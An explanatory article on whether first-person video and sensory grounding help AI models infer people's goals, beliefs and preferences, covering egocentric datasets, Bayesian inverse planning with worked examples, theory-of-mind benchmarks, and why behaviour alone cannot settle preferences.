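# Does First-Person Sensory Grounding Change What AI Models Learn About Human Intentions?

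## What first-person grounding and intention mean

Egocentric (first-person) video is recorded from the actor's own viewpoint, usually by a camera on the head or in a pair of glasses. Exocentric (third-person) video shows the actor from an outside camera. AI developers train models on both, and in the last few years they have gathered very large amounts of egocentric video, often to teach robots how hands handle objects. Many researchers also see it as a way to learn about the person wearing the camera. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026) write in their survey, *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, that such footage reveals the wearer's attention, behaviour and goals. If so, a model trained on it might better understand what people are trying to do and what they prefer.

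For example, a woman wearing a head camera might walk into her kitchen, open the cupboard above the counter and reach in while a second camera films her from across the room.

The head camera records her hand as it passes a box of tea and closes on a jar of coffee. It also shows the shelf in front of her, with the labels legible, and the kettle she turned towards a few seconds earlier. Because the camera moves with her head, the footage shows roughly where she was looking. Eyes can move while the head is still, so recovering the true direction of gaze takes extra cameras aimed at the eyes. The footage leaves out her face, most of her posture, and whatever is behind her, such as a guest at the table. Her fingers may also hide the jar just as she grips it. The camera across the room shows her whole body, up on tiptoe with one hand on the counter, as well as the guest and, when she turns that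 way, her face. But the cupboard door blocks its view of the shelf, and the jar is only a few pixels wide, if it is visible at all.

For *Ego-Exo4D*, Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2023) filmed skilled activities from first-person and third-person views at the same time. They say the first-person view captures close-up handling of objects and the camera wearer's attention, while the third-person view captures the full body and the surroundings. They argue that AI needs both to understand human skill.

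### Goal, intention, belief and preference

A goal is the state of affairs a person is trying to bring about now, such as a cup of coffee in front of a guest. An intention is a goal together with the plan the person has committed to for reaching it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The psychologists Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) apply it in *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* to someone who wants a closed box open. She could intend to cut the box or to fetch a key, and these would be different intentions with the same goal. If she cut the box to make kindling, the same movement would serve a different goal.

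One goal can also serve another. In the example of the box, fetching the key is a means to opening it, and opening it is a means to getting at a birthday present inside. Similarly, it is correct to say that the woman in the kitchen wants the jar in her hand, a pot of coffee, or a guest who feels welcome. Anyone who tests a model on goals therefore has to choose the level first, and that choice may determine which camera looks better. The head camera shows the jar clearly, but the guest, who is the reason she wants coffee, may be visible only from across the room.

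The word "committed" matters in the definition of intention because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) puts it, "Intention is not merely predominant desire." A person can want coffee more than anything else available and still not have decided to make any. She can also intend to do something next week without having started. The encyclopedia's example is a reviewer who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book. Video of a person's behaviour may show no trace of such an intention until the person begins to act on it.

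A belief is what a person takes to be true, whether or not it is. A woman reaches into the cupboard because she believes the coffee is there. If her husband moved it to the fridge this morning, an observer can make sense of her reach only by distinguishing her belief from the facts.

A preference is a lasting ranking of outcomes that explains which goals a person adopts across situations. A woman who reaches into a cupboard for coffee may prefer coffee to tea, or she may hate coffee and be making it for a guest. An observer who sees only that reach could identify her goal perfectly and still not know which is true.

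Tomasello and colleagues also describe the cues available to an onlooker. Effort and gaze direction often accompany an action, and a reaction often follows it: happiness at success, disappointment at failure, or surprise at an accident. If the jar drops, the head camera better records how it left her fingers. But it cannot film her face, where a look of surprise would mark the drop as an accident, although a microphone might catch a gasp. The evidence for a single intention is therefore split between the two recordings.

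Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone and to predict their behaviour from them. The term goes back to Premack and Woodruff, who asked in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978) whether an ape infers such states. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because the inferences yield predictions. They showed an adult chimpanzee videotapes of a human actor struggling with problems. One formal account of the ability is inverse planning, which infers the goals and beliefs that would make the observed actions sensible. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) tests theory of mind on egocentric video, with separate questions about the goals, beliefs and next actions of the camera wearer, the person whose viewpoint the video records. Separate questions are useful because a model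 could correctly name coffee as the woman's goal and still miss that she is looking for it in the wrong place.

### Grounding

A model trained only on text learns how the word "jar" relates to other words, such as "lid", "shelf" and "coffee". Grounding goes beyond these links between words by connecting a model's internal representations to perception or action. First-person sensory grounding comes from egocentric video and the signals recorded with it, such as sound, gaze and head movement. It does not imply that the model has a first-person perspective, which would mean treating the viewpoint as its own standpoint for action.

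Philosophers use "grounding" in several senses, and people who claim that a model is "grounded" often switch between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count five. Sensorimotor grounding, the tie to perception and movement, is closest to what egocentric video could supply. They think the deepest puzzle concerns referential grounding, which is whether a model's internal states are about things in the world at all. They argue that training on several kinds of input, or having a body, is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding, and that some language models may already have it through fine-tuning on human feedback. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise looks to the traces that human talk about the world has left in text as the source of any grounding language models have.

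If these philosophers are right, a text-trained model can mean jars by "jar", but it may still be bad at inferring why someone wants a jar from how their hand moves. Only experiments can show whether it has that skill.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that first-person data helps AI read intentions can mean three different things, and each calls for a different experiment.

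To test whether first-person input helps at the time of use, an experimenter keeps the model fixed and changes only the footage. The model receives video of a kitchen task from a head camera and then from across the room, and the experimenter counts how often it names the right goal in each case. If it does better with the head-camera view, the reason may simply be that a relevant object, such as a jar, was visible. Since the model is the same in both cases, the difference doesn't reflect a change in what it has learned.

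Testing whether training on such input changes what a model learns requires two models that differ only in their training footage, with equal amounts of footage and the same test for both. A model trained on head-camera footage may do well on more head-camera footage because it has adapted to the shaky picture and the hands blocking the view. A gain on other material, such as the outside view of the kitchen or a written story about the woman and her husband, would be much better evidence that the model had learned something about people.

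Acting in the world may teach a model something that watching does not. A model can watch thousands of hands close on jars without ever sending a command to a hand and seeing it miss. Embodied training, meaning training on the perceptions and actions of a human or robot body, can supply that experience. Robotics researchers have begun to compare human video with robot data. *HumanScale* (2026), for example, compared egocentric human video with equal amounts of real-robot data, at up to 5,000 hours, and the human video produced better robot models, especially in unfamiliar conditions. This result doesn't show that watching is enough, because both sets of models then went through the same further training to close the gap between human and robot bodies, so neither had only watched. The comparison also measured how well the models worked for robots, which is a different task from judging what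 a person wants.

### The recordings

*Ego4D* (2021) is the reference point for most of this work. It contains 3,670 hours of footage of daily life from 74 places in nine countries. The paper reports 931 camera wearers, while a project page, *The Ego4D Dataset*, lists 923. The footage shows people doing household chores, working and relaxing, mostly without a script, so it is one of the better places to look for goals that people chose for themselves. But it is limited as evidence about intentions. Only about 45 hours include recorded gaze. Zamani and Ziaeetabar add that the wearers cluster in cities and college towns, and that filming during the pandemic tilted the footage towards life at home.

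Ego-Exo4D is the closest dataset to the two-camera kitchen. It records 740 people in 13 cities doing activities such as cooking, repairing bikes, climbing, dancing and playing music. Each person wears recording glasses while four or five cameras on tripods film the same moments in sync. The total of 1,286 hours counts each camera's footage separately. The 5,035 takes average 2.6 minutes, so the activity itself comes to roughly 220 hours. Because the views match in time, a researcher can compare viewpoints fairly by changing the viewpoint and holding the behaviour constant. However, the organisers set the tasks. If they asked someone to make an omelette, her goal is known, but a viewer can learn little from the footage about whether she likes omelettes. Grauman and colleagues also prioritised experts, who are less likely to make mistakes or get distracted, so the failed attempts and false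 beliefs that test an observer most are probably rarer than in ordinary life.

The glasses in Ego-Exo4D are Meta's Project Aria, a research device rather than a consumer product. *Project Aria* (Engel, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2023) describes a frame of about 75 grams with a forward colour camera, two cameras for peripheral vision, two aimed at the wearer's eyes, seven microphones, and motion and location sensors. The battery lasted one to two hours. For the second generation (2025), Meta's *Introducing Aria Gen 2 Glasses* lists six to eight hours of battery life, on-device hand and eye tracking, and an optical pulse sensor. More than 200 academic and corporate partners use Aria glasses, according to Meta's *Aria Gen 2* page.

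Newer collections are far larger. *RxBrain* (2026) draws on Egocentric-10K, about 10,000 hours of factory work filmed by more than 2,000 workers. *HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) assembled a million hours of first- and third-person video, much of it from the web. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) kept only about 40,700 of those hours for its own 50,000-hour corpus. These projects focus mostly on hands, tools and objects because their goal is better robots. A factory worker's footage shows many short-term goals, but the employer chose most of them, and the footage shows little of the worker's own preferences.

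Developers train models on such footage either during pretraining, the first, broad training on as much material as they can gather, or during fine-tuning, later training on a smaller, targeted dataset. They link the video to language using narrations, which are written descriptions of each action that an annotator usually adds afterwards. One narration from Ego-Exo4D reads "C steps forward while shimmying her shoulders," where C stands for the camera wearer. EgoVLP, an early egocentric model, learned to match about 3.8 million video clips from Ego4D with their narrations.

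A sentence like that records a movement but not the reason for it, and narrations can omit the movement too. Li and colleagues describe a question that language models struggled to answer from narrations because no line mentioned the wearer reaching for the scissors, which the video showed. Ego-Exo4D partly addresses this by having wearers describe their own actions, since they know what the actions were for. A model trained on ordinary narrations gets an outsider's description of first-person video, so anything it learns about purpose has to come from the images, the order of events, or its earlier training on text.

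### Why the answer matters

An assistant that acts for people has to know what they want. Engel and colleagues argue that AI agents must adapt to each user's context and preferences, and that a person's record of clicks and searches covers only a small part of the experiences that matter to them. Li and colleagues call theory of mind crucial for assistants in wearable devices. Both groups work at Meta, which makes the glasses, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the point holds without their support. Suppose the woman finds the jar empty and says, "Get me some more of this." An assistant that misreads her goal orders another jar when she wanted the tin refilled from the bag on the top shelf. If it misses her plan, the coffee arrives by post on Thursday, though the guest is in the kitchen now. If it mistakes the guest's taste for hers, it will keep buying coffee she never drinks.

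The same knowledge can be used against her. Say the glasses record that she looks at the biscuits at eleven every night, and she has told the assistant that she wants to eat fewer of them. The assistant could leave biscuits off the shopping list, or ask her what she would like it to do. A company with access to the record could send her a biscuit discount at five to eleven. That would be manipulation, which means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. The assistant and the company need the same inference about her, so a model that makes it more accurately is more useful to both.

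## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and what a first-person record adds

An observer has to infer a person's goal from their movements alone. Inverse planning does this by predicting what the person would do under different goals and beliefs, then favouring those that make the observed movements likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare this inference to vision. Vision works back from an image to a scene, the reverse of what a graphics program does, and many scenes could have produced the same image.

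Actions are ambiguous. In one example, a woman walking down a street stops, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have just dropped a letter in a mailbox and be hurrying to her next errand. The movement alone doesn't show which, so the observer also needs expectations about what people usually want and how they try to get it.

### Predicting an action from a goal

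Researchers call the predictive half of the method the forward model. It begins with the state, which is how things really are, including which objects are in which cupboard and where the person is standing. Her observation is the part of the state she can perceive from there. Her belief is a set of probabilities over the states she considers possible, and each observation changes it. Her belief and goal together determine her action. The action changes the state, so the next round starts from a new position with a new view.

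*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a puzzle in which these steps are easy to follow. A player walks through a maze towards one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in boxes. The player might first think that a key is probably in box 3 and possibly in box 1. When she opens box 3 and finds it empty, the model sets the probability of every state with a key in that box to zero, and the other possibilities become more likely.

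People don't always take the best route, and an observer who assumed that they did would have to abandon a correct guess after one wasted step. Most versions of the method therefore assume choices that are only nearly rational. The usual rule, called softmax or Boltzmann choice, is:

Pr(a | b, g) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′))

Here a is an action, b is the person's belief and g is her goal. U(a) is how good she expects the action to be for reaching g, given b and the effort involved. The sum runs over every action a′ open to her. The number β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If β is zero, she acts at random, and her actions carry no information about her goal. If she is choosing between two cupboards and goes to the better one 90% of the time, doubling β would raise that to about 99%.

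The 2009 study treated effort as the distance a figure travelled through a maze to reach its goal, so a nearly rational figure took nearly the shortest path. The figure could see the whole maze, so its beliefs always matched the maze's real state and the observer had to infer only its goal.

### Running the prediction backwards

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped the assumption that the person sees everything. Their model uses Bayes' rule to turn the forward model around. For a single action, and with the letters slightly changed, the rule is:

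Pr(B₀, B₁, G, O, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, G) × Pr(B₁ | O, B₀) × Pr(O | S) × Pr(B₀, G, S)

The left side is the probability of one complete explanation, given that the person took action A. An explanation consists of her goal G, the state S, her observation O, and her beliefs before and after that observation, B₀ and B₁. The first factor on the right is the softmax rule, which gives how likely the action is for someone with that belief and goal. The second is how the observation changes her belief, and the third is what a person in her position would see. The last is the prior, or how plausible the combination was before she acted.

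The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right side for every combination and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding up all the explanations that share a goal gives the probability of that goal. For a longer sequence of actions, the observer repeats the calculation at each step. (Baker and colleagues have desires in the place of G, as a numerical value for each thing the person might want.)

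They tested the model with animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks sometimes come to campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From his office door the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, then turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

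Sixteen people who watched this judged that the student wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. The model's ratings were similar. An observer who assumes that a person's goal is whatever he walks towards can't reach this answer, because the Mexican truck never appears. The answer depends on the student's false belief, which observers inferred from the detour and the turn.

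The researchers also built simpler models for comparison. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, as the 2009 model would have, and it couldn't reproduce people's joint judgements about what he believed and wanted. Another assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked, and a third predicted people's ratings directly from the direction of movement, without representing beliefs or desires. The full model matched people's judgements across many such scenes. However, the scenes were simple, with a triangle moving around a small map seen from above, and the researchers had specified every possible desire and belief in advance.

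### A walk to a cupboard

A smaller example shows where a first-person record would enter the calculation. Suppose a person walks to cupboard B. She wants either a plate, which is in B, or a cup, which is in cupboard A, and before she moves the two are equally likely. The chance that she walks to B is 0.9 if she wants the plate, or if she wants the cup and wrongly thinks it is in B. If she wants the cup and knows it is in A, the chance is 0.1.

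An observer across the room doesn't know where she thinks the cup is. Suppose the observer puts the probability that she thinks it is in B at 0.2. Someone who wants the cup would then walk to B with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, which is 0.26. The two goals were equally likely at the start, so the probability that she wants the plate is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.26), or 0.78.

If the observer also has a first-person record of her morning showing that she last saw the cup in B, the probability that she thinks it is there rises to 0.9. The probability that she would go to B if she wanted the cup is then 0.82, and the probability that she wants the plate drops to 0.52. If the record shows instead that she last saw the cup in A, the probability that she thinks it is in B might be 0.02, and the probability that she wants the plate rises to 0.89.

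| What the observer has | Chance she thinks the cup is in B | Chance she wants the plate, after she walks to B | The same, after she opens B and closes it empty-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside view only | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Record: she last saw the cup in B | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Record: she last saw the cup in A | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

She makes the same movement in every row. The first-person record helps because it establishes what she believes. In the second row, it makes the observer less sure of her goal, which is correct because someone who thinks the cup is in B would go there for either object. An assistant with only the outside view might fetch her a plate because it puts the probability of that goal at 0.78. For a person who last saw the cup in B, the plate would be the wrong object almost half the time.

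In the formula, the record bears on Pr(O | S), the observer's estimate of what she could see. Baker and colleagues had to assume that the student could see in every direction and noticed everything in his line of sight. A head camera replaces that assumption with footage of what was in front of her. The footage still doesn't show what she believed, because she may have looked at the cup without noticing it, forgotten it, or heard from her husband that he had moved it. This is why the figures in the table are 0.9 and 0.02 instead of 1 and 0.

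The record also has to go back far enough to show where she last saw the cup. A clip that begins as she sets off for cupboard B doesn't, which is a drawback of short takes like those in Ego-Exo4D. An outside camera that caught her putting the cup away an hour earlier would serve almost as well as footage from her own viewpoint, which is only the most direct way to learn what she saw. First-person footage can also leave out information the observer needs. If she has only ever looked into B, her camera hasn't recorded the cup in A, so the observer can't tell that she won't find it in B.

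The last column adds a second action. She opens B, where the plate is clearly visible, and closes it without taking anything. Suppose the chance of that is 0.1 if she wants the plate and 0.9 if she wants the cup. The observer across the room now also favours the cup, though less strongly than an observer who knew that she last saw the plate in B. In the bottom row the odds are nearly even, because one of her two actions is unlikely whichever object she wants. So the first-person record is often most useful early on, which is also when an assistant can save her the most trouble.

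All of this is help at the time of use, and it leaves open what training on first-person video would teach a model.

### From one goal to a pattern of choices

The cupboard example assumes equal odds for the plate and the cup, but an observer who has watched the person before will have better odds to start from. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) tests whether AI models can form such expectations, using tasks from research on infants. One task is based on an experiment in which babies of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The experimenter then swapped the toys. The babies looked longer when the hand reached to the left again, now for the bear, which suggests that they had expected it to reach for the ball again.

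In the benchmark's version, a simple shape moves around a grid seen from above. A model watches eight trials in which the shape goes to the same object, and then a test trial in which it goes either to that object in a new place or to the other object in the old place. The model passes if it rates going to the other object as more surprising. Other tasks test whether the model predicts that a different shape will have its own favourite object, and that a shape will go to the other object when a wall surrounds its favourite, fetch a key only when a barrier makes one necessary, and take an efficient path. The deep-learning models that Gandhi and colleagues tested did not show the infants' pattern.

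An inverse-planning model from Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), described in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, did far better. It adds a layer above the goal, where each shape has its own probability of choosing each object and its own β for how efficiently it moves. After a shape makes eight trips to the blue object, the model predicts a ninth. For a new shape, the model starts again from the prior. If a wall blocks an object, the model removes that object from the options and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

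On the preference task, the Bayesian model rated the right trial as more plausible 99.7% of the time. The three neural networks scored between 26% and 48%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison favoured the Bayesian model because it received the exact position of everything on the grid and so had no images to interpret. Its designers had also built in the same assumptions about agents that the benchmark tests. Its success shows that those assumptions are sufficient for the tasks, but not that a model could learn them from video. The model also learns only how often each choice was made in the past, which is less than learning a preference.

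### Using language models to judge what is likely

In a grid world, a programmer can list every state and compute the cost of every path, but nobody can do that for a real kitchen. Language models offered a way around this because they have been trained on a great deal of text about what people do in kitchens. A language model can estimate how likely a person is to walk to the microwave if they want a cupcake and think there may be one inside. That estimate takes the place of the factor Pr(A | B₁, G).

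*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced both a test and a method of this kind. The test has 134 videos of a simulated person searching an apartment for everyday objects. Each of its 600 questions comes with a video clip, a text describing the apartment's contents and the person's actions, and two possible answers. Half the questions are about goals and half are about beliefs. In one clip, Emily passes a wine glass on a kitchen table without picking it up, then opens and closes a cabinet. By the end she may be heading for the microwave, which, according to the text, contains a cupcake. The model has to choose whether she is more likely to want the cupcake or a wine glass. The answer is the cupcake, since she has already walked past a glass.

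Their method, BIP-ALM, first converts the video and text into a list of simple facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and a list of actions. It then tracks what the person could have seen at each step. A small language model, which the researchers fine-tuned on simulated household activity, estimates how likely each action would be if each of the two possible answers were true. BIP-ALM multiplies these estimates over the whole sequence and picks the answer that makes the behaviour more likely. It got 76.7% of the questions right. GPT-4V, a multimodal model from OpenAI, got 44.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. People got 93.0%.

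Some questions state what a person wants and ask what she thinks when she is about to open a container that doesn't hold it. GPT-4V answered only 13% of these correctly, because it tended to confuse the actual state of the apartment with the person's beliefs. In the cupboard example, an observer who knows that the person wants the cup and sees her walk to B should raise the probability that she thinks the cup is there from 0.2 to 0.69, even though it isn't. GPT-4V's accuracy was only 4% when a person opened a container and closed it without taking anything. Jin and colleagues suspect it inferred that the goal had to be something inside.

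Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, tested whether a larger language model would judge actions better. Within the same Bayesian framework, increasing the model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%. Tuning a small model and applying the resulting changes to the large one helped more, with accuracy reaching 81.3%. The researchers trained the small model on simulated household behaviour and compared its probability for each action with that of a copy without this training. If training had doubled the small model's probability for walking to the fridge, the method also doubled the large model's probability for that action, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. Knowing how people act in these particular apartments seems to have helped more than general knowledge.

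A second person makes the inference harder. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has 900 three-option questions based on 225 interactions between two simulated people. In one, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him to try the bedroom cabinet. He looks, and it isn't there. Jessica may have been trying to help and been mistaken, or she may have misled him on purpose. Because her behaviour fits both explanations, the question adds that she knows what is in the cabinet, which implies that she meant to hinder him. Every question supplies some of the mental states in this way so that one answer stands out. This makes the test fair, but also easier than real life, where observers aren't told what other people are thinking.

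LIMP extends inverse planning to conversation. It uses GPT-4o to estimate how likely each action and remark would be if a person had a given belief, aim towards the other person, and idea of what the other wants. LIMP scored 76.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best multimodal model on its own and 93.5% for people.

GPT-4o got only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it a correct list of everything the two people did, so better vision doesn't explain the gain. The same model did much better as part of LIMP, apparently because inverse planning replaces the hard task of inferring a state of mind from behaviour with a series of easier ones, predicting behaviour from a state of mind. For example, Shi and colleagues say a language model can more easily write a lie for someone who wants to mislead than recognise that a person is lying.

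### Learning from behaviour without labels

These methods are slow because they score many hypotheses for every action, and an assistant in a kitchen has to keep up with the person it is helping. A model could learn to give the answer directly, but ordinary training would need thousands of examples labelled with what each person wanted and believed. Such labels are rare, and people who add them afterwards have to guess.

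Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, found a way to do without them. The model watches some behaviour and proposes several hypotheses about the person's mental state, with a probability for each. A separate program, either a path planner or a larger language model, estimates how well each hypothesis explains the behaviour. The model's reward is:

R = Σ qᵢ × log(P(actions | mᵢ) × P(mᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

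Here mᵢ is a hypothesis and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to hypotheses that are plausible in themselves and make the actions likely. The second part is higher when the model spreads probability across hypotheses, which discourages it from settling on one answer too soon. Together, they make the reward highest when the model gives the correct probabilities. If the only hypotheses in the cupboard example are "plate" and "cup", a model with the outside view gets the highest reward by answering 0.78 for the plate. Without the second part, it would get the highest reward by answering 1.

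The training worked well on small models. In a grid world where a figure wants to put two coloured blocks together, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 95.0%. On MMToM-QA, a 3-billion-parameter model went from 34.8% to 77.8%, ahead of GPT-5.2's best score of 73.5%. The top score in that comparison was 80.2%, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash combined with AutoToM, a much slower inverse-planning system.

Zhang and colleagues also had MindZero help people, which is closer to what an assistant would do. A helper in a simulated apartment watches someone set the table or load the dishwasher, works out the task, and fetches things. It isn't given a question that narrows down the options, so it has to come up with possible goals itself. If it commits to the wrong goal too soon, it fetches the wrong things and has to take them back. With simulated people, MindZero's help made the work 19.1% faster. That fell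 to 10.3% when the model could hold only one hypothesis at a time, and to 5.2% when the researchers removed the part of the reward that discourages early certainty.

In one study, twelve students did four such tasks through a computer interface. MindZero sped them up by 19.7% on average, compared with 2.6% for the same model without the training. On one task, the untrained model slowed them down by 18.5%. Gemini 3 Flash sped them up by 23.4% on average, but with so few participants, its lead over MindZero could be due to chance.

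A method that needs no labels would suit egocentric video, because most of its camera wearers never said what they were trying to do. But in the household tasks, MindZero relied on a language model with 235 billion parameters to judge whether a goal was plausible and whether the actions fitted it. The small model therefore learned from the larger model's interpretation of behaviour. The reward also can't distinguish between two goals that would produce the same actions and seem equally plausible before those actions are observed.

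### The newest scores, and who saw what

In October 2026, an AI method passed the average human score on both household tests. PIP-ToM, running on GPT-5.4, scored 95.5% on MMToM-QA and 94.6% on MuMA-ToM, as reported in *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The figures below for GPT-5.4 alone, and for LIMP on MMToM-QA, come from the same paper.

| Method | MMToM-QA (%) | MuMA-ToM (%) |
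|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 33 |
| People, on average | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 73.8 | 85.4 |
| BIP-ALM (2024) | 76.7 | 33.9 |
| LIMP (2025) | 55.3 | 76.6 |
| Scalable Bayesian planner (2025) | 81.3 | not tested |
| MindZero (2026) | 77.8 | not tested |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 (2026) | 95.5 | 94.6 |

The human figures are averages over individuals who each answered some of the questions. The majority answer was more accurate than these averages. It was correct for every question that people saw on MMToM-QA and for nearly all of those they saw on MuMA-ToM. People also still scored higher than PIP-ToM at judging whether someone meant to help or to hinder (94.4% against 89.0%).

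On its own, GPT-5.4 answered 98.0% of the belief questions in MMToM-QA correctly but only 49.7% of the goal questions, no better than chance. With PIP-ToM, its goal score rose to 91.3%, so the model had the knowledge it needed but was failing to apply it.

PIP-ToM builds on AutoToM by adding a separate store for each person, containing only what that person saw, heard or did. An event can count towards a claim about someone's belief only if that person had access to it. Liao and colleagues tested this addition by itself on 50 short written stories in which an object moves to a new place. They varied where the object went and whether a character saw it move. When the character hadn't seen the move, the method identified the character's belief correctly 22% of the time without the stores and 99% with them. Both versions always identified the object's real location correctly.

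This is the cupboard example on a larger scale, and it is the best evidence here that understanding a person can depend on having a record of what she saw. But the record in these stories was text, with tags for who could see and hear each event. In a real kitchen, someone would have to work out who saw and heard what. Footage from a camera on the person's head is an obvious source for this, but none of these tests includes any. The mazes, food trucks and infant tasks show shapes from above, and MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM show simulated people from outside. In the MindZero study, the students saw the apartment from their character's position as they steered through it, but the helper received a written list of objects and actions. EgoToM, however, is built on real egocentric video.

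## Preferences, and what behaviour alone cannot settle about them

A woman takes a piece of chocolate from a kitchen drawer every afternoon at four. A model that watches through a camera in her glasses could identify her goal each time and, after a week or two, predict that she will go to the drawer again the next day. It could still be wrong about what she prefers. She may like chocolate and be choosing well, or she may wish she didn't eat it and give in because the drawer is six steps away.

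These explanations call for different help. If she likes the chocolate, a good assistant puts it on the shopping list when the drawer runs low, but if she wants to abstain, the assistant should leave it off, or at least ask.

Inverse planning usually assumes which explanation is right. The softmax rule allows only random mistakes. Suppose she eats chocolate on 27 afternoons out of 30. Under the rule, β times the difference in utility between eating and abstaining is about 2.2, so an observer who assumes β is positive concludes that she clearly prefers to eat it. A weak-willed person does not fit this rule, because nearly all her mistakes are in the same direction.

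### One behaviour, many explanations

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how deep the problem goes. They describe a person by two things. Her reward function gives a score to every action in every situation, so it stands for what she wants. Her planner is whatever turns those wants into actions, including her skill, her forgetfulness and her biases. Together they produce her policy, which is what she would do in every situation:

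planner(reward function) = policy

They then assume the observer knows her complete policy, which no camera could supply. The observer can predict everything she will ever do, and only has to work out which part of her behaviour comes from what she wants and which from how she chooses.

A person's behaviour alone can't settle what she prefers, because it doesn't rule out any reward function. Even a reward function that ranks chocolate as the worst thing in the house will fit her behaviour when paired with some planner, since a planner could ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. The paper measures the practical effect as regret, the gap between the best result an assistant could have achieved for her and the result it did achieve. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

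All the explanations in this table predict chocolate at four o'clock:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Well | Buy more |
| To abstain | She gives in to whatever is close | Keep it out of the house |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine | Anything, since she doesn't care |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leave her alone |
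| The opposite of everything she does | She always picks the worst option | Stop her every time |

The last three are absurd, but the paper's main result is that Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't exclude them. Mindermann and Armstrong measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy. The absurd explanations are almost as short as the policy. For example, "she wants to do exactly what she does" needs only the policy and an instruction to award one point for every action in it.

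Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour also fails to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact reverse. In the softmax rule, choices depend only on the product of β and each action's value, which stays the same if both change sign. A woman who likes chocolate and usually picks what she likes will eat it on 27 afternoons out of 30, and so will a woman who hates it and usually picks what she hates. A program that describes one woman needs only a small change to describe the other.

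The remaining step is to show that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the absurd ones. The paper argues for this without proving it. A reasonable account of someone has to state how strong each of her biases is, and these strengths follow no simple pattern. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between and within cultures.

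This step is open to doubt. An explanation can be long and still be the shortest one that generates the behaviour, and that may be the case here if people really do work by combining wants with flawed planning. Physicists likewise prefer simple theories even though the laws of physics are complicated. But this objection doesn't solve the problem of reversed preferences. Even if the true explanation were slightly shorter than its reverse, no observation could widen the gap, because both predict the same behaviour. A follow-up essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but an assistant has to choose between the explanations, because it will buy the chocolate under one and throw it away under the other.

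### What hesitation can show

A first-person record can capture glances that an outside camera misses, but even glances that seem revealing can have several explanations. Suppose the glasses show that the woman looks at the drawer five times before four o'clock, opens it, closes it, walks away and comes back. She could be torn about whether to eat the chocolate, choosing between dark and milk, or checking that enough is left for her guests.

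Hesitation is evidence that a woman wishes to abstain only if women who wish to abstain hesitate more often than women who are happy with their habit. Suppose the first group hesitates on 60% of afternoons and the second on 20%. Each hesitation then triples the odds that she wishes to abstain. If the two explanations were equally likely at first and her hesitations are independent, three hesitations raise the probability to 96%. But people who love chocolate may linger over it, in which case the rates could be reversed. The same three hesitations would then lower the probability to 4%.

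The footage can't supply these rates, because glances and reversals are part of the policy, and even an observer who knew the whole policy couldn't resolve the ambiguity. A researcher could estimate the rates by filming many people and asking them afterwards whether they regretted what they ate. That would make the glances useful, but only by relying on self-reports.

### Assumptions that narrow the options

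Mindermann and Armstrong don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and weaknesses, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. They concern which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and observation alone can't establish them.

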